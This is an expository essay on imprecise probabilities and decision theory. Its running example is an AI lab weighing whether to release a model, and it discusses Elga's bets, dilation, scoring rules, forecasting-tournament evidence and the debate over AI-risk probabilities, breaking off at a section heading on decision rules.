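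Others would take 0.5 as the neutral credence when the evidence favours neither side, but which credence is neutral depends on how the forecaster describes the question. Suppose all a lab knows is that a rival will catch up in 6 to 24 months. If it spreads its probability evenly over the months, the chance that the rival takes less than a year is 1/3. If it spreads its probability evenly over the rival's speed, measured as the fraction of the gap closed each month, the chance is 2/3. The months and the speed describe the same fact. Jake Chandler used a puzzle of this kind to argue that no precise credence can express suspended judgement about a quantity under both descriptions. The set of all probability functions can do so, but a set that wide has serious problems of its own.

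Miriam Schoenfield has argued that evidence always supports some precise credence, and that people may lack it only because their ability to calculate is limited. This explains some imprecision well, such as a snap judgement about a thousand coin tosses, but it doesn't show that a perfect calculator could derive one number from a single precedent and a few rival models. Still, as Carr (2019) points out, precise credences come with elegant and well-understood rules for consistency, learning and choice. Most arguments against ranges concern what happens to those rules when precision is given up.

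### How much evidence, and which way it points

Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours a claim, from its weight, which is how much of it there is. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses has a credence of about 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin may also say 0.5, but with far less evidence. A representor can represent this difference, with 0.5 for the tested coin and a wide range for the untested one.

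Defenders of precision answer that the difference shows up in resilience, meaning how little a credence would be expected to move with more evidence. Suppose someone starts by treating every bias of the strange coin as equally likely. After one head, their credence in another head rises from 0.5 to 0.67. After 100 evenly split tosses, one more head raises it only from 0.5 to about 0.505. A precise believer can therefore represent the weight of evidence. But if they simply maximise expected value, they can't justify preferring a bet on the familiar coin, a kind of preference many people show with Ellsberg's urn.

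The width of a range is also an unreliable measure of the weight of evidence. Two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other provide plenty of evidence but may leave the range wide. *Vague Credence* (Lyon, 2015) describes an urn in which between 0% and 70% of the balls are blue. A trustworthy friend says the share is 30 to 60%, so the range narrows. An even more trustworthy friend then says the first was lying, and the range returns to roughly where it began. So the argument from weight gives some support to ranges, but less than people who equate width with ignorance think.

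### Indecision and indifference

Kaplan insists on distinguishing indifference, which is judging two options equally good, from indecision, which involves no such judgement. A small improvement to one option can test for the difference. The one-unit bonus settled the choice for a lab that valued release and withholding equally, but not for the lab with the 0.3 to 0.7 range. That lab would need an improvement of more than 4 units for release to be better under every function.

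Critics can reply that undecided people may have precise credences or values without knowing it, and this must be true of some. But the test at least answers the behaviourist objection that we can't tell indecision from indifference by how people choose.

### Two bets that guarantee a gain

The best-known argument for single numbers is in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Applied to G, the argument begins with someone offering the lab's forecaster two bets in quick succession. The forecaster knows from the start that both are coming.

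| | G true | G false | Expected value for p(G) from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 | −2.5 to 7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Refusing both bets is foolish, since taking both guarantees 5 units. A forecaster with a precise credence would never refuse both, because the two expected values add up to 5, so at least one is positive. But each bet alone has a negative expected value under some functions in the representor, so a permissive rule lets the forecaster refuse A and then B. Elga concluded that no plausible rule for choosing with imprecise credences could forbid this, and that rational credences must therefore be precise.

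That conclusion was too strong. A cautious forecaster who compares the lowest expected value of each option and thinks ahead will take both A and B. If they have already taken A, adding B raises the lowest expected value from −2.5 to 5, so they will add it. If they have refused A, they will also refuse B and end up with nothing. They therefore start by taking A, since that leads to 5 rather than 0. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich separately pointed out that a decision rule for imprecise credences can forbid refusing both, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum.

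Permissive rules need a different fix. Anna Mahtani's survey *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the proposal that a sequence of choices is permissible only if some single function recommends the whole sequence. This rules out refusing both bets, because no function recommends that. Sarah Moss instead allows a person to refuse A, change their mind, and refuse B for a different reason.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong, and that a decision rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets without requiring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a failure of decision rules would not by itself discredit a model of belief, since the same reasoning would prove that all goods are comparable. That is little help to a lab that wants its beliefs to guide its decisions. Elga's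 bets are better evidence against judging each choice in isolation than against holding a range.

### Trading down

Money pumps work on preferences directly. Suppose a lab has arranged for a partner to help hospitals repair their systems if the lab releases its model this month, a benefit of one unit whether or not G is true. The lab withholds the model instead, which its range permits. Three months later, having learned nothing new, it releases the model, which its range also permits. By then the partner is no longer available, so the outcome is one unit worse, under every probability function the lab holds, than if it had released the model as planned.

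Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), uses sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete, meaning that any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. His argument relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on options that are no longer available. Without this principle, the lab can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse under every function than one it has already turned down. It would then keep withholding in month three unless something changed.

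Under that policy, two labs with the same beliefs and the same options may have to act differently because one of them turned down an option earlier. Gustafsson would call that irrational. Yet organisations often bind themselves to past decisions, and a board that remembers what it rejected seems no less reasonable than one that forgets. The money pump is also a weaker objection than it looks, since the lab's range permits each step without requiring it. It does show that a lab with imprecise credences needs to keep records of what it turned down, which a lab with precise credences could do without.

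### Scoring a range

Another argument for precision is based on accuracy. The Brier score is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. The rule is strictly proper, which means every precise forecaster expects their own credence to score better than any other. Someone with a credence of 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 if they report 0.6, and 0.25 if they report 0.5 or 0.7.

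Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule which gives an imprecise credence a single real number can be strictly proper. For example, suppose a rule uses the Brier score, where lower is better, for precise credences, and gives the range 0.3 to 0.7 the same score, s, whether the claim turns out true or false. A precise credence of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If s is below 0.25, someone who knows that a coin is fair should expect to become more accurate by replacing 0.5 with the range, which is absurd because they already know the chance. If s is 0.25 or more, the range can never be more accurate than 0.5.

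Schoenfield argued in 2017 that if a measure of accuracy meets certain conditions, and accuracy is all that matters in a belief, then evidence can never require imprecise credences. On some versions of the argument, it can't even permit them. Either assumption can be rejected. For example, someone who thinks that a belief should also reflect how much evidence there is can accept the impossibility theorem and keep the range. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler gave a neater proof of the theorem, along with a property weaker than strict propriety that a score for imprecise credences can have. Ben Levinstein argued that the problem arises only if a person's credence is definitely a range, and not if it is indeterminate which precise credence they have.

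The mathematicians established a limit on scoring, but they did not prove that a forecaster who gives a number for G will be closer to the truth than one who declines to.

### When learning widens the range

Dilation is the spreading of credences after new evidence, as in the earlier three prisoners example. The usual example uses a coin. Let X be the claim that a rival lab has already trained a comparable model, and suppose a forecaster's credence in X is 0.3 to 0.7. An employee of the rival lab who knows whether X is true tosses a fair coin in private, then truthfully reports either "heads if and only if X" or "heads if and only if not X".

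Before the report, every function gives heads a probability of 0.5 and treats the toss as independent of X. A function that gives X a probability of x therefore gives "heads and X" 0.5x and "tails and not X" 0.5(1 − x), which add up to 0.5 for "heads if and only if X". After a report that this is true, the function's probability for heads is 0.5x / 0.5 = x. After the opposite report, it is 1 − x.

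| Probability of X | Heads, before the report | Heads, after "if and only if X" | Heads, after "if and only if not X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The forecaster's credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, whichever report arrives. Roger White thinks this refutes imprecise credence. The report seems to reveal nothing about a coin the forecaster knows to be fair. And since the forecaster can see in advance that their credence will be 0.3 to 0.7 whatever they hear, it seems they should adopt that range now, even though they know the chance is 0.5. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* describes the problem as a clash between two principles that most philosophers accept: that people should match their credences to known chances, and that they should defer to credences they know they will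 have once they are better informed.

Joyce denies that the report is irrelevant. If X were the claim that the forecaster had just won the lottery, hearing "heads if and only if X" would make tails almost certain. The report leaves heads at 0.5 only for a credence function that gives X exactly 0.5, and the forecaster has no grounds for singling that function out. They have received evidence about the coin without knowing whether it favors heads or tails.

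The table also provides a partial answer to White's second complaint. The two reports produce the same interval but different beliefs, because the function that ends at 0.3 after one report ends at 0.7 after the other. Someone who tracks the whole set will therefore end up with a different opinion depending on which report arrives.

Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, explore avoiding dilation by changing the updating rule or by excluding the sets that give rise to it. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, trace it to dependence. Dilation happens only if the report raises the probability of heads on some functions and lowers it on others. They call it improper when the set leaves out something the forecaster knows about how the events are related, and they think that adding this knowledge can sometimes prevent the spread. They also think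 White is wrong to infer that an irrelevant report must be independent of the toss, and that Joyce is wrong to think the theory forces him to accept dilation. But a forecaster who keeps every function in the table and conditionalises each one ends up with the wider range, so avoiding dilation requires changing the set or the updating rule.

Dilation also causes a practical problem. Suppose a ticket that pays 1 if the coin landed heads costs 0.45. Before the report, the ticket is worth 0.05 more than its price under every credence function in the set. Afterwards, its value minus its price ranges from −0.15 to 0.25, and a cautious forecaster won't buy it. If they could buy only after the report, they would pay up to 0.05 to avoid hearing it. The statistician I. J. Good showed that free information never has negative expected value in the precise theory. Defenders of ranges have been able to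 preserve only part of this result.

Eva and Stern weaken the case for going back to single numbers. They drop numerical credences and assume only that people make judgements such as "I am at least as confident in this as in that". Modest rules for such judgements still lead to a similar loss of opinion, provided that people may decline to compare claims they have no evidence about. Anyone who distinguishes suspending judgement from being equally confident therefore has to deal with something like dilation. A forecaster can avoid this by treating ignorance about X as a credence of 0.5, but Kaplan originally objected to doing that.

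### Ranges that never narrow

Inertia is the opposite problem. Suppose the lab's credence in G covers every value between 0 and 1, and ten quarters in a row bring news twice as likely if G is true as if it is false. Assuming the reports are independent of one another once we know whether G is true, each one doubles the odds on G under every function, so together they multiply the odds by 1,024. A function that started at about 0.001 ends up at about 0.5, but the range still runs from 0 to 1 after two and a half years of good news, because for every value in between, some function ends up there.

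Mahtani shows that the problem doesn't depend on including functions that start at 0 or 1. Someone who draws a coin of unknown bias may start with a range that covers every probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1. Even after 24 heads in a row, some function in the set will still assign a probability of 0.0001 to heads on the 25th toss.

This did not trouble the statistician Peter Walley, who regarded a completely open range as a trivial model of complete ignorance. Ranges that stop just short of it can narrow quickly as evidence comes in. If the lab had started with a range from 0.01 to 0.99, the same ten reports would have narrowed it to between 0.91 and nearly 1. Susanna Rinard concludes that the completely open range is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to drop probability functions that gave very low probability to what actually happened, though nobody has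 fully worked out the details.

These replies succeed, but they weaken the case for ranges. If evidence alone determined which probabilities belong in the set, a forecaster with no evidence would have to include all of them and could never learn. Learning therefore requires judgement that goes beyond the evidence, which is the same kind of judgement that critics of single numbers object to.

### Between a number and a set

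Several theories try to combine the advantages of a range and a single number. The most conservative puts a second probability distribution over the functions in the set. If the forecaster uses this distribution to average the functions, they end up with a single credence again, as with the bent coin. If they use it in some other way, the theory departs from the standard one as much as a representor does.

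Lyon proposes a fuzzy set, in which probability functions belong to the set to different degrees. For his own credence in rain that day, membership peaks at 0.8 and falls gradually on either side, with most of it between 0.55 and 0.95. He stresses that these degrees are not probabilities that one of the functions is correct, so they don't justify averaging the functions. Lyon suggests that people report both the peak, which shows where the belief is located, and the interval, which shows how far it spreads. He presents evidence that doing so makes combined forecasts more accurate.

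Ellsberg suggested combining a best estimate with the worst case. A person multiplies an option's estimated value by their confidence in the estimate, x, and adds its lowest expected value multiplied by 1 − x. With a best estimate of 0.5 for G and the one-unit bonus, release has an estimated value of 1 and a lowest value of −3, for a total of 4x − 3. Withholding has a total of zero, so release scores higher only if x is above 0.75. The calculation is easy to follow, but the lab now has to justify a precise value for x.

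### What the functions stand for

Whether Elga's bets refute imprecise credence depends partly on what a representor is meant to describe. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that imprecise credence can avoid the refutation if it is a kind of vagueness, like that of "tall". Each function in the representor is then one acceptable way of making a vague belief exact.

In *How to Read a Representor*, Elliott accepts this vagueness reading for narrow ranges. People with credences of 0.339 and 0.341 behave almost identically, so a belief could easily resemble both. But no belief could closely resemble both certainty that a claim is true and certainty that it is false, because the two have almost nothing in common. The lab's range is closer to this second case than its modest width suggests, because a forecaster would advise strongly against broad release at 0.3 and strongly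 for it at 0.7. The vagueness reading is therefore least helpful when, as here, values in the range support opposite decisions.

On another reading, the set records only comparisons, such as that one claim is more likely than another. Elliott objects that decisions need more than an ordering. Suppose one gamble pays $1 if G is true and another pays $2 if G is false. A person should take the first if their whole range for G lies above 2/3, and the second if their whole range lies between 1/2 and 2/3. In both cases they consider G more likely than not, so comparisons between G and its negation can't explain the difference.

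Elliott suggests that a representor stands for whatever state plays the representor's role in our best theories of learning and choice. If he is right, how a representor guides choices is part of what it means, so defenders of ranges can't set Elga's argument aside as a problem for decision theory alone.

### Is 0.3 any better than 0.55?

Critics argue that ranges are arbitrary in the same way as single numbers. If nothing justifies 0.55 over 0.54, nothing justifies a lower bound of 0.3 over 0.31, and a range has two unexplained numbers instead of one. Replacing the set with a set of sets doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of which sets to include also needs a justification.

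David Christensen defends ranges by comparing them to a map that places Lake Champlain between two exact latitudes. No lake has an exact southernmost point, but he argues that the two latitudes still describe the lake far better than a single latitude in the middle. Patrick Maher replies that some beliefs, such as a belief about intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, have much fuzzier edges than any lake, and that a single number is simpler and probably more useful. Beliefs about the long-run effects of AI surely have similarly fuzzy edges.

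Christensen's reply is still important because a rough boundary can be good enough for a purpose. With the one-unit bonus, release breaks even at a probability of 0.45. Moving the lower bound from 0.3 to 0.31, or even to 0.4, still leaves the lab with no verdict, because release is better on some of the functions and worse on others. If the bound rises past 0.45, the lab goes from having no verdict to favouring release. A forecaster with a single number who moves from 0.44 to 0.46 switches from advising against release to advising for it.

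This protection disappears if the lab considers only the worst case. It would then withhold the model if its lower bound were 0.44 and release it if the bound were 0.46. The exact bound would determine the decision just as a single number would, and it would be as hard to defend. How much the objection matters therefore depends on the decision rule.

### Decisions made once, about the distant future

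The objection that a single number is arbitrary is stronger when the question is what a release will do over decades. A weather forecaster who starts with a poorly supported 0.7 will soon learn whether it rains on about 70% of such days, and can adjust. A lab gets no such feedback on a claim about 2100. The appeal to resilience is also less useful over decades, because little of the evidence that could change the credence will arrive before the decision, though further thought or a new causal model might still change it.

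Inertia is a weaker objection to ranges when forecasting the distant future, because a precise credence will also barely move if no relevant evidence arrives. But forecasters may respond to the lack of evidence by widening the range to run from 0 to 1, after which even good evidence could not narrow it. Dilation may become more common in practice, because the meaning of news about AI so often depends on other facts. For example, a rival company's delayed launch is reassuring if the company found a danger and is fixing it, but worrying if the company is keeping a powerful model for its own use.

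Even if nobody offers a lab bets like Elga's, it can face a similar pair of projects. A broad release might gain 15 units if institutions adapt quickly and lose 10 if they don't, while a fund for emergency repairs might do the reverse. A cautious committee that reviewed the projects in separate meetings could reject both, even though together they would do 5 units of good in either case. Real projects rarely offset each other so exactly. The committee could avoid this mistake by reviewing the projects together, which doesn't require a single credence in G.

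The argument has nonetheless influenced how people think about the long run. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which borrows Elga's title, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, relies on his paper to dismiss the worry that impartial concern for others can't justify preferring any action to another, because there are possible outcomes nobody has thought of. This worry does depend on imprecise credences, as the post argues, but Elga's bets alone can't refute it, because several rules for choosing with ranges avoid refusing both bets.

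The accuracy theorems have the least practical bearing on forecasts about the distant future, because no one can score a forecast about 2200 in time to reward or retrain the forecaster. They matter much more for claims that resolve within a year or two, such as how soon a rival catches up. Those forecasts can receive a strictly proper score, but only if the forecaster reports a single number.

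## Do single numbers make better forecasts?

A forecaster can report a single number even if nearby numbers feel just as good. Scoring enough forecasts against what happens will show whether the nearby numbers are in fact as good. If the difference between 0.55 and 0.5 is arbitrary, replacing one with the other should not make forecasts less accurate on average.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018) tested whether single numbers make better forecasts in world politics, a subject that many analysts consider too complex for exact probabilities. These analysts often prefer words, which readers can misinterpret. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report gave the plan "a fair chance of success". The report's author meant "not too good", but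 President Kennedy took the phrase to mean favourable odds.

### What rounding costs

The Brier score, where lower is better, puts a price on rounding. Suppose an event has probability q and a forecaster reports r. The expected score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The first term on the right reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for reporting a number other than q. If 0.65 is correct, a forecaster who reports it expects a score of 0.2275. Rounding it to 0.75 worsens the expected score by 0.01, to 0.2375. Rounding a correct 0.12 to 0.10 worsens the expected score by only 0.0004. The first rounding moves the forecast five times as far as the second, so its penalty is 25 times as large.

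Rounding can also help if the original forecast was wrong. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.95 to events that happen 80% of the time incurs a penalty of 0.0225. Rounding their forecasts to 0.83 would cut the penalty to about 0.001. Vague language could therefore make overconfident analysts more accurate, but we need data to tell whether it does.

### 888,328 forecasts

The data came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them an hour's training in probability. Each year it named the top 2% of performers "superforecasters".

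Friedman and colleagues sorted these forecasts into bins based on how intelligence analysts express uncertainty, then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Phrases such as "we judge" imply only that a claim is probably true, so they give two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence give three, and every forecast in the top third becomes 83.3%. Official lists of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain" give seven. In one list the seven bins are equally wide, while a 2015 version has narrower bins at the extremes and wider ones for "likely" and "unlikely".

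The table gives the average percentage by which rounding worsened each group's Brier score.

| Group | Average score before rounding | 7 bins (2015 list) | 7 equal bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

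Rounding made every group less accurate on average, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. The superforecasters' percentage losses look so large partly because their scores were close to zero before rounding. Someone who correctly gives an event a 2% chance expects a score of about 0.02, and rounding the forecast to 25% nearly quadruples that score. A few questions also raise the superforecasters' average loss. Their median loss was 142% with two bins and 10% with seven equal bins.

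Rounding worsened scores least in the middle of the scale. With seven equal bins, rounding forecasts between 43% and 56% worsened the average score by 1.3% for all forecasters and 1.8% for superforecasters. Rounding the most extreme forecasts worsened superforecasters' scores by 86% on average. For all forecasters, it worsened the mean score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median, perhaps because some of these forecasts were overconfident.

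Easy questions don't explain the result. The researchers set aside about 109,000 forecasts of at most 5% or at least 95% made within two weeks of a question's closing date. They divided the rest into three equal groups by time horizon, and the findings were broadly the same in each. Sorting the questions into eleven regions and fifteen topics did little to predict where precision would help.

They also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer caused a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, which makes each bin about 9 percentage points wide. Distinctions within a bin may still have had some value, since a small loss can go undetected. Training, teamwork and experience were associated with finer distinctions, although a loss was also easier to detect among people who answered more questions, because they supplied more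 data. Education and numeracy made little difference once the researchers allowed for forecasting skill.

### From rounding to ranges

The researcher Carl Shulman rejects imprecise credences partly because of this evidence. He argues that making credences coarser discards information, which matters even more when a conclusion rests on several premises. For example, if a harm requires five independent steps, each with a probability of 0.65, the chance of the harm is about 0.12. Rounding each step to 0.75 doubles that chance to about 0.24.

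Using a representor avoids the error that rounding caused in this case. If a forecaster gives each step a range of 0.6 to 0.7, the chance of the harm runs from about 0.08 to 0.17. The result is less definite, since the upper end is now more than twice the lower end, but the range still contains the right answer.

The tournament therefore compares exact numbers with cruder numbers, not with imprecise credences. Friedman and colleagues justify using midpoints by saying that a probability equally likely to fall anywhere in a range has an expected value at the middle of the range. That is true of the bent coin, but not of a representor, whose functions have no weights. Everyone in the tournament gave numerical probabilities, and none were randomly assigned to report ranges, so the data can't show how accurate or useful their ranges would have been.

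Other forecasting research has the same gap. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, note that such research effectively covers only clearly defined events and numerical probabilities. This research mostly leaves out forecasters who decline to give a number. So a lack of evidence that ranges work is weak evidence against them, especially since no score for a range can have all the properties that make the Brier score useful.

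The Bay of Pigs report misled Kennedy because it used a phrase with no agreed meaning, so it isn't evidence against ranges either. If it had given a range of 20 to 40%, he would have known that the Joint Chiefs thought failure more likely than success.

Shulman also distrusts some ranges because they look too convenient. In one example he discusses, someone's credence that an action would speed up AI ran from 0.4 to 0.6. He points out that this is the only range of that width that averages to 0.5, and so to an expected impact of zero. The lab's range for G is open to the same suspicion, because release and withholding are equally good exactly at its midpoint. But that symmetry matters only if the lab averages the range. Without averaging, the lab would still have no verdict if its range were 0.35 to 0.75, because that range also includes functions on both sides of 0.5.

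The study does more to weaken a common reason for adopting a range, which is that forecasters often say they can't tell 0.55 from 0.6 and would be guessing if they chose between them. On the tournament's questions, distinctions that many analysts would call arbitrary carried information. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about how finely they can judge probabilities. Before a lab's forecasters settle on 0.3 to 0.7 for a question that will resolve within months, they should give single numbers for a batch of similar questions and check whether rounding makes their scores worse.

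Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, shows that the appeal to lost information has limits. He imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain at 0.50496847 and says that dropping the last digits would waste information. Almost nobody would find this persuasive, so he thinks the real dispute is over how imprecise beliefs should be in each case. A reader replied that 0.5 is just as precise, since both are single numbers, and that the longer one merely suggests more confidence in the estimate than anyone could have. The reply is right about the digits, and even if the longer number were correct, rounding it to 0.5 would add only about 0.00002 to the expected Brier score. But the reply doesn't show that the evidence always favours one number over its neighbours, which Clifton denies.

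A small loss of accuracy can still matter to a decision. Rounding a correct 0.55 to 0.5 adds just 0.0025 to the expected score, but in the lab's case it removes the whole advantage of release. If the lab's forecasters could make such distinctions reliably about G, a single number would be valuable. The tournament had no questions like G, so the lab can't use it to find out whether they could.

### Beyond 76 days

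Forecasters in the tournament made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show how precision affects accuracy over several years. The results were consistent across the tournament's time horizons, which is reassuring about forecasts for next quarter, but they don't show whether the same holds for forecasts ten years ahead.

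Critics of long-range forecasting have often relied on Philip Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, which found that their forecasts were less accurate for more distant events. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long range subjective probability*, point out that the rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the kind of outcome. The earlier research also had no direct data on whether forecasting is futile beyond three or five years.

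Researchers revisited two sets of forecasts about which countries would have nuclear weapons and which national borders would change. By 2022, the first set was 34 years old and the second was 25. According to a commentary on the results, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, forecasters classified more than 90% of cases correctly. Experts did better than non-experts on nuclear weapons, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, but not on borders.

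This is the best evidence here that people can know something about politics 25 years ahead. But most countries neither acquire nuclear weapons nor change their borders in that time, so someone who always predicted no change would probably have scored well too. The experts' advantage on nuclear weapons is more impressive, but Tetlock and his co-authors accept in a later reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, that it could be due to chance. If researchers made 20 independent comparisons between equally skilled groups, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 64%.

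Even if the advantage is real, it would be hard to transfer to forecasts of indirect effects. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, and past decades offer many cases to learn from. The forecasters also only had to predict what would happen, whereas a lab needs to know how releasing a model would change the future. In the earlier example, an imagined release changed catastrophic risk by 0.08 percentage points. Overlooking that effect would add only 0.00000064 to a forecaster's expected Brier score, so someone could have an excellent record without any skill at estimating such differences.

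AI systems now make forecasts too, and the Forecasting Research Institute compares them with people's on a benchmark called ForecastBench. In 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters were ahead overall, and also on questions drawn from datasets, where AI has structural advantages. Only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, and most of those had the shortest horizons. Good Judgment also has a financial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and AI systems have improved quickly enough that the ranking may already have changed.

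Better AI forecasters could make single numbers more useful for the early links in a causal chain, such as whether a rival will launch a comparable model by spring. They could also search for precedents that people miss. But nobody can score an AI system's forecasts for 2060 any sooner than they can score a person's. If an AI system gave G a probability of 0.58, the lab would still have to decide whether the system's record on short-term questions was a reason to trust that number.

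Early accuracy wasn't related to views about long-run risk in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but short-run skill probably still helps with long-run forecasting, since people who understand how governments and companies behave this year should be better able to think about the next decade. The lab therefore has a reason to listen to good forecasters about the long run, but not to expect the 9-point distinctions that superforecasters managed over a few months.

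### Are the numbers worth using at all?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on even the best forecasters' probabilities of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, an accepted theory or a record of good judgement, but they think none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

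Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction from AI has no comparable set of cases. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Large asteroid impacts also have no close precedent in human history, but scientists can estimate how often they happen from physics and thousands of small impacts. No accepted theory connects technical progress and governance to extinction in a way that would allow a similar estimate.

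Narayanan and Kapoor make a mathematical argument about track records. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but the second never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's reports are wrong only for the 1% of events with probabilities below 0.01, and by at most one percentage point. The expected difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores is therefore about 0.0000003. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the forecasters would need to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better. With a logarithmic score, they would need about a hundred million.

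These figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so luck affects each separately. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and the Brier comparison would need only about 100,000 questions, roughly 1,000 of them about events with probabilities below 1%. That is still far more than the 380 questions in the Good Judgment tournament and, more importantly, none of the questions could be about extinction. The difficulty comes more from the lack of similar events than from the scoring rule.

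Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future whether or not they attach numbers to them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and Hickman asked by how much. A number gives others something to examine, and changes in it show how a forecaster responds to news.

One of her examples illustrates this. A person who gives extinction a probability of one in a million, and a major AI-enabled cyberattack 1%, sees the attack happen and raises the probability of extinction to one in a thousand. Someone who began at 10% for extinction and 80% for the attack moves only to 10.2%. The numbers help explain why the same news affects the two people differently. They also expose an unintended error, which nobody could have found if the first person had moved from "negligible" to "a bit worrying".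 Evidence with a probability of 1% can multiply a credence by at most 100, so the first person can't consistently go above one in 10,000.

Hickman also points to a Metaculus question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January, then jumped to 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, commentators published contradictory verdicts that readers had no obvious way to combine. This is a good case for using numbers to track a developing crisis. But the invasion came 75 days after the question opened, almost exactly the average horizon in the Good Judgment data, so the example gives much weaker support for assigning a probability to extinction by 2100.

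The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record. They also allow that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision makers. They object to governments relying on such forecasts, because they think governments must justify burdensome rules, such as limits on openly released models, to the public. A lab could therefore use a speculative probability in its own planning without contradicting them, although its decision also imposes risks on people who never agreed to it.

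Their argument doesn't favour ranges over single numbers either. If precedent and theory don't support a 3% chance of extinction, they also don't support a lower bound of 0.4% or an upper bound of 12%. They say in a footnote that a forecaster's true belief tends to be a wide range, but they then discuss its mean and median, so they are describing uncertainty about a number rather than a representor.

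Hickman's defence allows for ranges, because a lower and an upper probability are numbers too, and others can check that every probability function in a representor responds consistently to evidence. But ranges are harder to test against outcomes. Someone who gives 0.3 to 0.7 to each of 100 similar claims will look wrong only if far fewer than 30 or far more than 70 come true.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense under many estimates of AI risk, not just one, and that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A broad release by the lab can't meet both conditions, because it does good on balance at one end of the lab's range for G and harm at the other.

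## How can a lab or regulator choose when the probabilities disagree?

A forecaster with one probability function can choose the option with the highest expected value. With a representor, which is a set of probability functions, the best option under one function may be the worst under another, so maximising expected value doesn't settle which option to choose. As Mogensen notes in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), anyone with imprecise credences needs a different rule.

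Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare three decision rules: maximality, E-admissibility and gamma-maximin. All three reject an option if some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability function in the set. They reduce to maximising expected value when the set contains only one function, but differ when it contains functions that disagree.

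To compare the rules, we can add a fourth option, vetted-only release, in which the lab gives the model to a fixed list of partners and never widens access. We then assign invented values to all four options. The probability of G, p, ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 whichever option the lab chooses.

| Option | Value if G | Value if not G | Expected value | At p = 0.3 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
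| Broad release | 10 | −10 | 20p − 10 | −4 | 4 |
| Staged release | 4 | −2 | 6p − 2 | −0.2 | 2.2 |
| Vetted-only release | 1.3 | −0.7 | 2p − 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Broad and staged release are equally good when 20p − 10 = 6p − 2, which gives p = 8/14, or about 0.571. Staged release and withholding are equally good when 6p − 2 = 0, which gives p = 1/3. So broad release is best above 0.571, staged release is best between 0.333 and 0.571, and withholding is best below 0.333. Vetted-only release is never best, because staged release is better than it when p is above 0.325 and withholding is better than it when p is below 0.35.

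### Four rules, four answers

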